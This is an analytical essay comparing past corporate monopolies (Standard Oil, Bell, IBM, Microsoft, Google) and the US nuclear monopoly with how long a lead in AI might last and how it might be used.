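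The order in which AI replaces people also matters. A country that automated its factories while people still ran its courts, police and army would be somewhat like Norway when it found oil. If it automated the army first, a leader could stop needing soldiers while most citizens still had jobs and paid taxes. Those citizens might notice little change until they tried to vote the leader out.

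## Did dominant firms keep their hold on past technologies?

Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890, making it illegal to monopolise an industry, and the US government has since used it against the companies that dominated oil, telephones, computers and internet search. How long those companies stayed dominant, and what their owners kept afterwards, give some idea of what might happen to a dominant AI company.

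A dominant company can lose its place without its industry becoming less concentrated. IBM dominated computing until the 1980s, and then Microsoft, one of its suppliers, did. Whether the same company stays on top matters most to people who fear a seizure of power. People who fear gradual control through ownership have more reason to ask whether the few largest companies keep a large share of the market, even if those companies change, because the same investors can own both the old leader and the new one.

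| Company or industry | Peak share | Years of dominance | What weakened it | What the owners kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | About 90% of US oil refining | About 1880 to 1911 | New oilfields and rivals, then a break-up | Shares in all 34 successors |
| Bell System (AT&T) | About 80% of US telephones | 1876 to 1894, then about 1920 to 1984 | Expiring patents, later new entrants and a break-up | Shares in all eight successors |
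| IBM | About 70% of the computer market | Mid-1950s to mid-1980s | Personal computers | A smaller business in large computers |
| Microsoft | Over 90% of PC operating systems | Since about 1990 | Smartphones and the web | Most of the PC market, and new businesses |
| US railways | Seven groups, two thirds of the track | About 1900 to the 1930s | Regulation, then cars and lorries | The lines, at regulated prices |
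| Google | About 90% of US searches | Over a decade so far | Possibly AI chatbots | Everything so far |

### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870. Over the next decade it bought competitors and got railways to carry its oil at a discount, until it refined about 90 per cent of American oil. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered the company to leave the trust that bound Rockefeller's businesses together. The owners moved the centre of the business to New Jersey, where the law was more permissive, and went on running it as one company.

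New competitors weakened Standard Oil before the courts broke it up. Drillers struck a huge amount of oil at Spindletop in Texas in 1901, and companies such as Gulf and Texaco grew up around the new fields. When the US Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil to split into 34 companies in 1911, its share of refining had already fallen to about 64 per cent.

Standard Oil's owners lost very little when the company was broken up. Each shareholder received shares in all the new companies, so the same people owned businesses that were now supposed to compete. The shares rose sharply as more people bought cars and needed petrol. By 1913 Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of Standard Oil, was worth around $900 million, equal to more than 2 per cent of the country's annual output. Three of the seven Western companies that dominated poorer countries' oil until the 1970s were pieces of Standard Oil.

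Although Rockefeller had a dominant market share and the largest fortune in the country, he couldn't stop the government from breaking up his company. But the government took 21 years after the Sherman Act to do it, and it let him keep his fortune.

### The Bell System

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876. After his main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies started up, and by 1907 they had nearly half of US telephones. The Bell company, AT&T, then won back the market by buying many of the independents and refusing to connect others to its long-distance lines. By the 1930s it had about 80 per cent of telephones and carried almost all long-distance calls.

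Officials came to accept the telephone as a natural monopoly because building two sets of wires and switches made little sense. In return, AT&T had to give others access to its network on equal terms, according to Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026). A 1956 settlement with the government also required AT&T to license its patents to other companies.

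The government sued again in 1974, and AT&T broke up in 1984. Seven regional companies took over local calls, while AT&T kept long-distance calls and faced competitors with equal access to local lines. Its share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to less than half in 1996. Shareholders again received a stake in every successor. One of the regional companies later bought AT&T and took its name, and six of the seven eventually became part of either this new AT&T or Verizon.

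Bell's history shows that an early burst of competition may not last. Its monopoly of the American telephone industry persisted for most of the twentieth century, though an observer in 1907 could reasonably have concluded that it was over.

### IBM and Microsoft

IBM dominated tabulating machines, which sorted and counted punched cards, before it dominated computers. In the early 1950s it owned about 90 per cent of the tabulating machines in the United States, and many of its customers later rented its computers. In the 1960s and 1970s IBM took well over half of the computer industry's revenue, according to ITIF's *Dominant Companies Are Part of the Tech Industry's DNA* (2025). ITIF, a think tank that generally defends large technology companies, doubts that any computer company will be as dominant again.

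The US government sued IBM in January 1969 and dropped the case thirteen years later. While the case was pending, IBM began selling its software separately from its machines, which helped other software companies compete. But it lost control of the industry only after it brought out a personal computer in 1981. To save time, IBM bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. Many companies copied the machine, and both suppliers were free to sell to them. IBM lost almost $16 billion between 1991 and 1993, but it still makes most of the very large computers that banks use.

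Microsoft's operating systems ran on more than 90 per cent of personal computers through the 1990s. When a new web browser, Netscape Navigator, threatened to make the choice of operating system less important, Microsoft built its own browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows. Netscape's share of browser users fell from about 90 per cent in 1996 to 12 per cent in 2001, according to *Is This Time Different?*, a 2019 paper by the economist Ryan Bourne for the libertarian Cato Institute.

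The government sued Microsoft in 1998, and a judge ordered a break-up in 2000. An appeals court cancelled the break-up in 2001, though it agreed that Microsoft had broken the law. Microsoft settled and had to share technical information with competitors, but Netscape had already lost the browser market by then.

Smartphones weakened Microsoft more than the lawsuit did. In 2017 Google's Android overtook Windows as the operating system people used most to go online. But Windows still runs on about 70 per cent of personal computers, and Microsoft has used some of its profits to build a cloud business and invest in OpenAI. Its shareholders are far richer than they were when it had a monopoly.

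ITIF argues that governments curbed some of these companies' practices but that "it was changing technology that humbled the giants of the past". Brookings gives more credit to policy, saying that the 1956 AT&T settlement and IBM's separation of software from hardware made room for competitors. ITIF's account fits IBM's fall better, because the government had already dropped its case when cheap copies of IBM's personal computer flooded the market. AT&T's fall fits Brookings' account better, since new long-distance companies needed the law to get equal connections to AT&T's customers. Microsoft is harder to judge, because the lawsuit may have made it more cautious about crushing Google when Google was small, but nobody knows what it would have done otherwise.

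### Railways after the crash

A financial crash can concentrate an industry by bankrupting its weaker companies. After the Panic of 1873, financiers such as J.P. Morgan took over and combined failed American railways. By the early 1900s, seven groups controlled two thirds of the country's track, according to Mihir Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. The groups averaged less than a tenth of the national total each, but a farmer with only one line nearby still faced a monopoly.

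Even so, Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from railways went to people other than the owners. An Iowa farmer who could ship grain to Chicago could afford to specialise and buy machinery, and the railway collected only the freight charge. Kshirsagar gives three reasons why the owners couldn't take more. They charged by weight and distance, not by the value of the crop. They couldn't see which farms were most profitable. They also lacked the skills to take over their customers' business, and later the legal freedom to do so. Some of these limits came from regulation, which Congress began in 1887 but didn't make effective for nearly two decades.

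Kshirsagar fears that AI's owners will face none of these limits. No regulator caps what they charge, they can see how customers use their models, and they already sell products that compete with those customers. A crash might also help newcomers less than earlier crashes did. After the dot-com crash, internet companies could build on fibre-optic cable that bankrupt telecoms firms had laid, and much of it is still in use. Kshirsagar estimates that AI chips stay useful for only one to three years. He expects only the richest companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, could keep replacing their chips through a downturn.

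AI prices have fallen steeply so far, which is evidence against the first part of this argument, since customers keep more of the benefit as long as several developers compete for them. The second part is more worrying because it describes how that competition could end. A developer with heavy commitments to its suppliers might fail in a crash even if its models were excellent, and its competitors could then buy its assets.

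### Google's search monopoly

Google has handled about 90 per cent of American searches for years, and the Department of Justice has described the market as "frozen in place for over a decade". The department sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying other companies to make it the default search engine on their phones and browsers. Google paid Apple alone an estimated $20 billion in 2022 (Vaheesan, 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*).

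The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser at once, and its Android phone system later if other measures failed. Mehta refused in September 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025), he reasoned that the government hadn't shown that milder measures would fail, that Google owed much of its success to having a better search engine, and that separating Chrome from the rest of Google would be "incredibly messy and highly risky". The rise of AI chatbots as possible competitors also played a key part in the ruling, according to DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025).

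The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which Judge Mehta signed on 5 December, still allows Google to pay to be the default search engine, but no such deal can last more than a year or shut out competitors. Google must sell approved competitors some of its search data at cost. While they build their own search engines, it must also supply them with results for up to 40 per cent of their US queries in the first year and a smaller share after that. The restrictions also cover Google's AI assistants, to stop it from buying the same position in AI. They took effect in February 2026 and expire six years later.

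Both sides have appealed. The government wants the court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), while Google wants the whole verdict thrown out. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December. In September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to break up Google's advertising business in a separate case, although she had found an illegal monopoly there too.

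Vaheesan, whose employer supported the government in both cases, thinks the judges left Google with the means it had used to break the law. Mehta's reliance on competition from AI is risky in any case. Chatbots may well take searches away from Google, but Google makes one of the leading chatbots and owns part of Anthropic, which makes another. IBM stayed dominant when computers replaced punched cards, so a new technology doesn't always displace the old leader.

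The case was also slow. More than five years passed between the lawsuit and the first restrictions, and ChatGPT didn't exist when the government sued.

### A century of American tax records

*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses US tax records from 1918 to 2018 to examine whether large companies as a group have become less dominant, which histories of single companies can't show. The tax authority sorts corporations into size brackets and publishes the number of corporations in each bracket and their total assets, sales or income.

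One way to find the share of the largest 1 per cent is to add up the brackets from the top. If there were 500,000 corporations, the largest 1 per cent would be 5,000. If the top few brackets held 4,200 corporations, the researchers would count all of those and take the other 800 from the next bracket down. Their main method instead fits a smooth curve to the brackets, and the two methods give almost identical results.

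In 1931 the largest 1 per cent of corporations owned 70 per cent of all corporate assets, and in 2018 they owned 97 per cent. The share of the largest 0.1 per cent rose from 47 to 88 per cent. Sales are less concentrated, but the top 1 per cent's share of those also rose, from 60 per cent in 1959 to 80 per cent in 2018. The increase in assets reached almost every part of the economy, though at different times:

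| Average share of assets, largest 1% of corporations | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

The researchers think concentration rose mainly because large-scale production became more efficient, according to a summary by Chicago Booth, Ma's business school. Manufacturing became concentrated as mass production spread, and shops and services did so later, when computers made it easier to run hundreds of branches. Concentration also tended to rise in an industry when research and information technology made up more of its investment. Changes in regulation and global trade fit the timing less well.

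These figures are weaker evidence about capture than they seem, because the largest 0.1 per cent of corporations became a much bigger group. The United States had 463,000 corporations in 1930 and 5.8 million in 2010, so the group grew from about 460 companies to about 5,800. Its average member owned about 0.1 per cent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s but only about 0.015 per cent recently. Kwon and colleagues found a similar rise when they tracked a fixed number of companies, but that number was 5,000 for the economy as a whole. They note that studies of a few giants, such as the top 20, tend to find weaker trends.

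Manufacturing is closer to the kind of capture people worry about. The 100 largest manufacturers owned around 20 per cent of the industry's assets in 1909 and more than half by the 1970s.

The tax tables don't identify companies, so they can't show whether the same ones remained the largest. They also measure size rather than market power. A large company that enters a new market can make that market more competitive while raising its own share of the national total. Steady growth in market power would probably have raised profits as a percentage of sales, but these have shown no long-term trend. The share of jobs at the largest 1 per cent of employers has risen only slightly, from 55 per cent in 1979 to about 60 per cent in the 2010s.

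Still, the study counts against the hope that new technology naturally breaks up big business. Cars, electric power, computers and the internet all spread during that century, while large companies' share kept rising. In a shorter article with the same title, Kwon, Zimmermann and Ma say AI could either continue the trend by making huge organisations easier to manage or reverse it by helping small ones coordinate without a central boss.

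### Fallen giants and survivors

Bourne's paper describes companies that commentators once thought no rival could displace. MySpace had 73 per cent of visits to social networks in early 2008 and about 30 per cent of the market by the end of 2009. Nokia made 39 per cent of the world's smartphones in late 2009 and 8 per cent in early 2012. Kodak sold 90 per cent of American film in 1976 and went bankrupt in 2012. Bourne argues, following the economist Joseph Schumpeter, that the greatest threat to a dominant company comes from products that make its own obsolete. He concludes that governments shouldn't act on predictions of lasting monopoly, because such predictions have often been wrong.

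In several of Bourne's cases, a new dominant firm replaced the old one. Facebook replaced MySpace, and Google's Chrome replaced Internet Explorer and has about 64 per cent of browser users. Search also became far more concentrated. Yahoo was the most popular search engine in 1997, with about 34 per cent of users, and Google, which overtook it, now has about 92 per cent worldwide.

Kodak's fall also took much longer than its place on the list suggests. It was already selling 94 per cent of American film in the years up to 1920, and sales of film cameras didn't peak until 2000. A company that dominates its industry for eighty years before a new technology ruins it is poor evidence that monopolies are short-lived. A Kodak engineer invented the digital camera in 1975, but the company was making too much money from film to promote it.

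The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz argues the opposite in *Market Power Is Permanent, and Technological Competition Does Not Remove It* (2023). In an ordinary industry, high profits attract newcomers who hire workers, buy equipment and sell the same thing for less, until the extra profit is gone. In a technological industry, a newcomer has to invent something better than the leader's product, and the leader has many ways to stop the newcomer. It can keep updating its product so that new patents overlap with expiring ones, tie its products together, and collect data on its customers. It can also buy challengers. Microsoft acquired 237 companies between 1987 and 2020.

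Even a challenger with better technology may prefer a deal with the dominant firm to driving it out of business. In the 1880s Westinghouse bought Nikola Tesla's patents on alternating current, which proved superior to the direct current that General Electric relied on. The two companies shared their patents and, by Kurz's account, jointly monopolised the market for half a century. Kurz concludes that only public policy can reduce this kind of power, and points out that monopoly profits' share of American corporate income fell after 1901 and rose after 1981, when the government turned towards free-market policies.

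Later events have weakened one of Kurz's recent examples. He wrote that Microsoft had "nullified" the threat from OpenAI by investing $13 billion in it, but OpenAI has since become a very large company that Microsoft doesn't control. Microsoft's shareholders have still gained from OpenAI's success through Microsoft's stake in it.

Bourne and Kurz both chose cases that support their arguments. Bourne denies cherry-picking and says he could give many more examples like his. But he looked for companies that people had wrongly called unbeatable, which excludes any company that is still unbeaten. Kurz names Procter & Gamble, DuPont and Johnson & Johnson, all more than a century old, but leaves out most of the companies that were powerful when those three were young. A company can also survive for a century without dominating a market.

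A fair test would follow every company that dominated a market in a given year, such as 1950. Kurz comes a little closer to this by covering all publicly traded American companies in 2019. He estimated how much of their stock market value came from expected monopoly profits rather than from the assets they owned. Companies founded after 1973 accounted for 48 per cent of this monopoly wealth, and companies more than a century old for 25 per cent.

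Kurz treats this as evidence of permanence, but newcomers gained nearly half the total in 46 years. At a steady rate, about 7 per cent would have changed hands in any five years. This supports Bourne about the long run and Kurz about the short run.

### How fast did dominance erode?

Standard Oil and IBM each dominated their industries for about thirty years, Bell for much longer, and Microsoft still has most of the PC market after more than thirty. Their decline could be fast or slow once it began. If a company's market share falls from *S*₀ to *S*₁ over *t* years at a steady proportional rate, the time it takes to halve is

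$$h = \frac{t \ln 2}{\ln (S_0/S_1)}$$

and after five years the company has 2 to the power of −5/*h* of its original share.

| Company | Fall in market share | Time to halve | Part of its share left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil (refining) | 90% to 64%, 1880–1911 | 63 years | 95% |
| AT&T (long distance) | 90% to 48%, 1984–1996 | 13 years | 77% |
| Xerox (photocopiers) | Nearly 100% to 54%, 1970–1978 | 9 years | 68% |
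| Microsoft (browsers) | 88% to 3%, 2001–2019 | 4 years | 39% |
| Nokia (smartphones) | 39% to 8%, 2009–2012 | 1 year | 3% |

Nokia and Internet Explorer lost their dominance much faster than the older companies. Their customers could switch easily, whereas Standard Oil's rivals had to build refineries and pipelines. AI resembles both cases, since a business can change its model supplier fairly easily but a new developer needs data centres.

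The table makes competition look more effective than it was, because it includes only companies that declined and starts measuring just before their share fell. People living under a monopoly don't know when its decline will start. If dominance lasts thirty years on average and is equally likely to end at any moment, the chance that it ends within the next five years is 1 − *e*^(−5/30), or about 15 per cent.

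AI could speed this up by helping challengers invent better products, but it would also help the leader improve its own. It wouldn't do much to shorten antitrust cases, which need time for evidence, argument and appeals. The cases against Standard Oil, AT&T and Google each took five years or more to produce a remedy. If the transition period lasts only a few years, a monopoly that exists at the start will probably outlast it, unless a government acts much faster than the American government has before.

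However, no single firm has yet established a lasting lead in the market for AI models. The leading firms have changed places quickly so far, while their combined share of the market has grown.

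## Did leading states keep their hold on past technologies?

Other governments can end a government's monopoly on a weapon by building the weapon too, but no court can break it up. Until a rival builds the weapon, little restrains the leader except practical limits, public opinion and its own judgement. The closest precedent so far for the lead people fear in AI is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted from the first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

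The United States never used its nuclear monopoly to disarm or subdue the Soviet Union. It may have been unable to or chosen not to. If it chose not to, another country with such a lead might choose differently.

### How many bombs were there?

The official totals come from the US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher totals, but the department worked from the government's own records.

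| Year | Official total | Gartner's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The 1949 figure may include bombs built after the Soviet test. Not every bomb was ready to use, either. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for seven bombs, and none was fully assembled.

Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry the atomic bomb, and each could carry only one. At the end of 1946 the Strategic Air Command, which would have flown the missions, had 23 of them, and on average 42 per cent of all its aircraft were fit to fly. If the modified bombers were in no better condition than the rest, about ten could have taken off. Early in 1948 there were still only 35. Because of secrecy, mechanics waited up to six months for permission to work on the aircraft, and one manufacturer designed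 a new bomber without knowing the size of the bomb, which then didn't fit.

Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, calls America's atomic forces in these years largely a "paper tiger". A 1947 war plan called for dropping 34 atomic bombs on 24 Soviet cities, including seven on Moscow, followed by more atomic bombing if the Soviet Union kept fighting. The planners assumed they would have at least 100 bombs, but in June 1948 there were about 50. Some targets were too far away for crews to fly back. Crews might never have found others, because much of the information about them was out of date.

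In May 1949 a committee reporting to the heads of the American armed services concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, according to the historian David Holloway in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. American planners expected that the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe anyway and that the Allies would then have to fight their way back, as in 1944 and 1945.

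### What Truman did with the monopoly

The United States initially offered to give up the bomb, on conditions. Under the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, an international authority would control every dangerous stage of atomic production, starting with uranium mining, and inspect all countries. No government could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would hand over its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy them first, and the talks failed.

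The plan probably had little chance. Carl Robichaud, writing in the magazine Asterisk, quotes the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman wouldn't give up his either.

Truman made no explicit atomic threats against the Soviet Union. In September 1945 his secretary of state reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the Soviets kept stalling, but they made no concessions. Stalin feared that concessions would look weak and invite more pressure. Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman sent B-29s to Europe as a signal, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb.

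That July the military asked Truman for custody of the bombs, which the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held. He refused. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2025) quotes him telling the meeting that "this isn't a military weapon", because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. In September, Truman tacitly approved a policy that left any decision to use the bomb to the president. Wellerstein traces Truman's aversion to the bomb to August 1945. Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, summarises Wellerstein's account that Truman realised only after the attack that Hiroshima was a city and not a military base, and that nobody had warned him a second bomb would follow.

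### Calls to strike first

Some Americans wanted to use the nuclear monopoly before it ended. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the bomb, thought war with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union was inevitable and would be less destructive if the United States attacked early. The historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war, an attack on a rival before it becomes too dangerous, was widespread. But leaders were often cryptic about it, because striking first went against a powerful American ideal.

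*NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council paper of April 1950, set out the government's reasons for rejecting a preventive war, though the American atomic monopoly had ended by then. It argued that atomic bombing alone wouldn't make the Soviet government surrender, and that the Soviet army could still take most of Europe and Asia. A long war would follow and cripple Western Europe. Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and the guilt would be "morally corrosive". Even after a victory, it would be hard to build a stable international order. The paper also ruled out using the bomb for blackmail, saying the country was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority". When the navy secretary publicly favoured a war for the sake of peace that August, the government disowned his remarks.

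These reasons include both military weakness and moral objections, so it is hard to tell which of them prevented the bombing. If bombing had seemed likely to bring a quick and easy victory, the moral objections would have been the only reason against it.

### A forecast that was almost four years out

American officials also expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build a bomb. In 1948 the intelligence paper *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest that was even "remotely possible". According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, CIA analysts were still giving those dates in 1949. The first Soviet test came almost four years before the most probable date and about ten months before the earliest.

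*How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, shows that people with more access to secrets tended to make worse predictions of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, gave estimates from 5 to 20 years. He knew that an organisation under his control held 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. Several physicists with less information guessed about five or six years. Groves was right that a shortage of uranium and a ruined economy would slow the Soviet project more than the physics would. But uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it, and Stalin could force an impoverished country to put the bomb first.

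Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, also helped by passing on the design of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, which would explain between a quarter and a half of the error in the mid-1953 forecast. Even without spies, the monopoly would probably have ended by 1951.

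The next American lead was shorter. The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union showed in November 1955 that it could build one.

### Was the lead ever decisive?

Battle's account of the missing bombs and aircraft suggests that the United States never had a decisive strategic advantage during its nuclear monopoly. Norris (2013) similarly argues in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that, over the whole Cold War, the Soviet Union eventually matched every technical advance and the United States could never sustain or exploit its superiority. *Rethinking the Bomb*, an article on American strategy, quotes two political scientists who found that atomic bombs have given states "precious little coercive leverage". But the article shows that American governments kept seeking nuclear superiority for decades, so they evidently thought it had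 some value.

People who think the United States had a decisive lead and declined to use it reply that the arsenal was small partly by choice. In September 1945 the air force asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. The stockpile passed 123 in 1949 and 466 in 1952. The country might have reached those numbers sooner if it had kept its factories and air force on a war footing. It also might not have needed to destroy 70 cities, because the threat of losing Moscow and the main arms factories could have been enough to make Stalin accept inspectors.

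Inspecting Soviet nuclear sites would have required knowing where they were. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, and it misjudged the date of the Soviet bomb by almost four years, so it would have had trouble finding a hidden reactor.

The stockpile figures support the sceptics for 1945 to 1947, when the United States had too few bombs and aircraft for a decisive attack, but support them less with each later year. By 1950 the United States had 299 bombs, while the Soviet Union had got enough plutonium for its second only in November 1949. American superiority was therefore probably greater just after the monopoly ended than during it. Truman still didn't use the bomb in Korea, even after China entered the war. This was again partly for practical reasons, since Korea had few good targets and America's allies strongly opposed using it.

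Restraint therefore explains part of what happened, and much of that restraint depended on who was president. Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, was more willing to consider using the bomb. He told his advisers in 1953 that the "tabu" around atomic weapons would have to be destroyed.

### Why only nine states have the bomb

After the Soviet test, most experts expected the bomb to spread widely. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might be able to build it by the 1970s. He had relied on a secret study that named eight countries as possible newcomers within ten years. Four of them, China, India, Israel and South Africa, built bombs, though South Africa later dismantled its six. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, never did. Today nine countries have the bomb: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

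Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, argues that most governments without nuclear weapons weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against building them. They weren't held back by ignorance. About two dozen countries keep some of the necessary abilities in reserve, and Pakistan and North Korea showed that even a poor country can succeed if its government will accept the sacrifices.

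The United States gave its allies less reason to build a bomb by promising to defend those that went without one, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. Controls on materials also made a bomb harder to build. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only specialised plants can make, and after India's first nuclear test in 1974 the exporting countries tightened their rules on selling the equipment. Governments that pursued a bomb also risked sanctions or an attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

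The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did little at first. France, China, India, Israel and several others stayed out, and inspectors could visit only the sites a government declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme until 1991. The rules became stricter after such failures, and the treaty now has 191 signatories. Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than anything else. That is hard to test, because many of the countries that followed the norm also had a superpower to protect them.

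This success limited the number of owners but not the power of the largest. At the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were targeting each other with about 57,000 nuclear weapons. Though enemies, they had cooperated to keep everyone else from getting the bomb. A few countries can therefore keep a technology to themselves for eighty years even if no single country can monopolise it for five. People who think control by a few would be safer can point out that none of the nine nuclear states has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while those who fear capture can reply that other countries have had to live with decisions made by the nine.

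### Britain's telegraph cables

Unlike nuclear weapons, the telegraph was a technology few countries could do without. British companies laid and owned most of the world's undersea cables from the 1860s, and by the historian Daniel Headrick's count they owned about two thirds of the total length in 1892. One route around the world, the All-Red Line, came ashore only on territory in the British Empire.

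In peacetime the cables carried everybody's trade, news and diplomacy, so Britain's rivals benefited too. Reddy, in a short essay comparing the cable network with AI, describes how Britain used the network as a weapon. When war broke out in August 1914, Britain cut Germany's cables, which forced German overseas messages onto routes that Britain could monitor, censor or block. In January 1917 the German foreign minister secretly offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. British codebreakers read his telegram, which had travelled through Britain on a line that American diplomats used, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

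Other countries didn't like depending on Britain and laid cables of their own, so the British share fell to about 56 per cent by 1908. At that rate the share would have taken almost 70 years to halve, an even slower decline than Standard Oil's. Radio was a greater threat. By the late 1920s shortwave stations could send messages so much more cheaply that Britain merged its cable and radio companies to save the cables.

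Britain's dominance lasted about sixty years and helped it win a war, but the United States and Germany still overtook British industry during that time.

### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a general explanation for results like this in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that with a general-purpose technology, one that is useful across the whole economy, a country's rise depends more on how widely it adopts the technology than on whether it was first. Adoption takes decades and depends more on a large supply of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors. His account differs from a common theory in which a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits.

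In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically because it used machine tools and interchangeable parts in many more industries and trained many mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected Japan to become the leading economy. But the United States had more people trained in software and used computers more widely.

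A country can gain more from wide use of AI than from having better AI. Suppose one country's AI makes its users 50 per cent more productive, but only a tenth of its workers use it. If all workers were equally productive before, output rises by 5 per cent. Another country's AI raises its users' productivity by only 30 per cent, but half of its workers use it, so output rises by 15 per cent. On this view, the few months' gap between American and Chinese models matters less than how many businesses in each country use AI well.

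Ding's evidence covers economic growth over decades. It counts against the idea that the first country to build transformative AI will automatically have the strongest economy, but it has little bearing on a sudden seizure of power. A government that alone had AI able to disable its rivals' weapons wouldn't need businesses across its economy to use it too. AI may also spread faster than machine tools did, since it can be delivered as a software update and do some of the work that once required trained engineers.

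### What carries over to AI

The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb years before it had a large arsenal, because it had to build each bomb separately. AI would remove most of that delay, because running more copies of a trained model takes only more chips. A country with the only advanced AI could therefore use its lead almost at once, and a monopoly of several months might matter more than America's four-year nuclear monopoly did.

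Easy copying also makes a lead easier to lose. Fuchs could hand over a bomb design, but Stalin still had to find uranium and build reactors. A spy who steals a model's trained parameters has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Without very good security, a monopoly on AI would probably be more dangerous than the monopoly on the bomb but end sooner.

Chips are the nearest equivalent to bomb material. Groves lost his hold on uranium because there was plenty more in the ground, whereas making advanced chips takes years of practice and machines that only one company sells. A country or alliance that controlled the chip supply might therefore keep its hold longer than Groves did. Robichaud thinks computing power is probably AI's choke point, but he points out that it is hard to tell whether a data centre is being used for good or harm. Nuclear inspectors know which materials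 and plants to watch, while the same chips can help to design a medicine or a weapon.

Countries that gave up the bomb could still have nuclear power, so they lost little that mattered to their economies. Giving up advanced AI would mean losing tools that businesses use every day, and few governments would agree to that. A treaty might have a better chance if it covered only the most dangerous abilities, but those may be part of the same models people use at work.

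Because other countries use AI every day, the leader can also threaten them with something milder than war. A threat to raise the price of AI or cut off access to it would be believable, as a similar threat over Britain's cables was, whereas nobody would have believed an American threat to bomb a city over a trade dispute. The US government has already suspended access to two of Anthropic's models. Reddy advises countries that depend on foreign AI to use several suppliers and keep spare computing capacity at home or with allies. Open-weight models make this easier than building a second cable network was, provided a country has the chips to run them.

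A rival's progress in AI may be harder to detect than a nuclear test. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within a week of the first Soviet test, and Truman announced the news on 23 September 1949. Training a model releases no such debris, so each side might have to guess whether the other had caught up. A government that wrongly feared it was behind could take risks to catch up.

Truman's restraint was also backed by a practical safeguard that AI lacks. A civilian commission held the bombs, so a general who wanted to use one had to ask the commission and the president. An AI company trains, stores and runs its own models, so its chief executive can use them without asking anyone outside the company.
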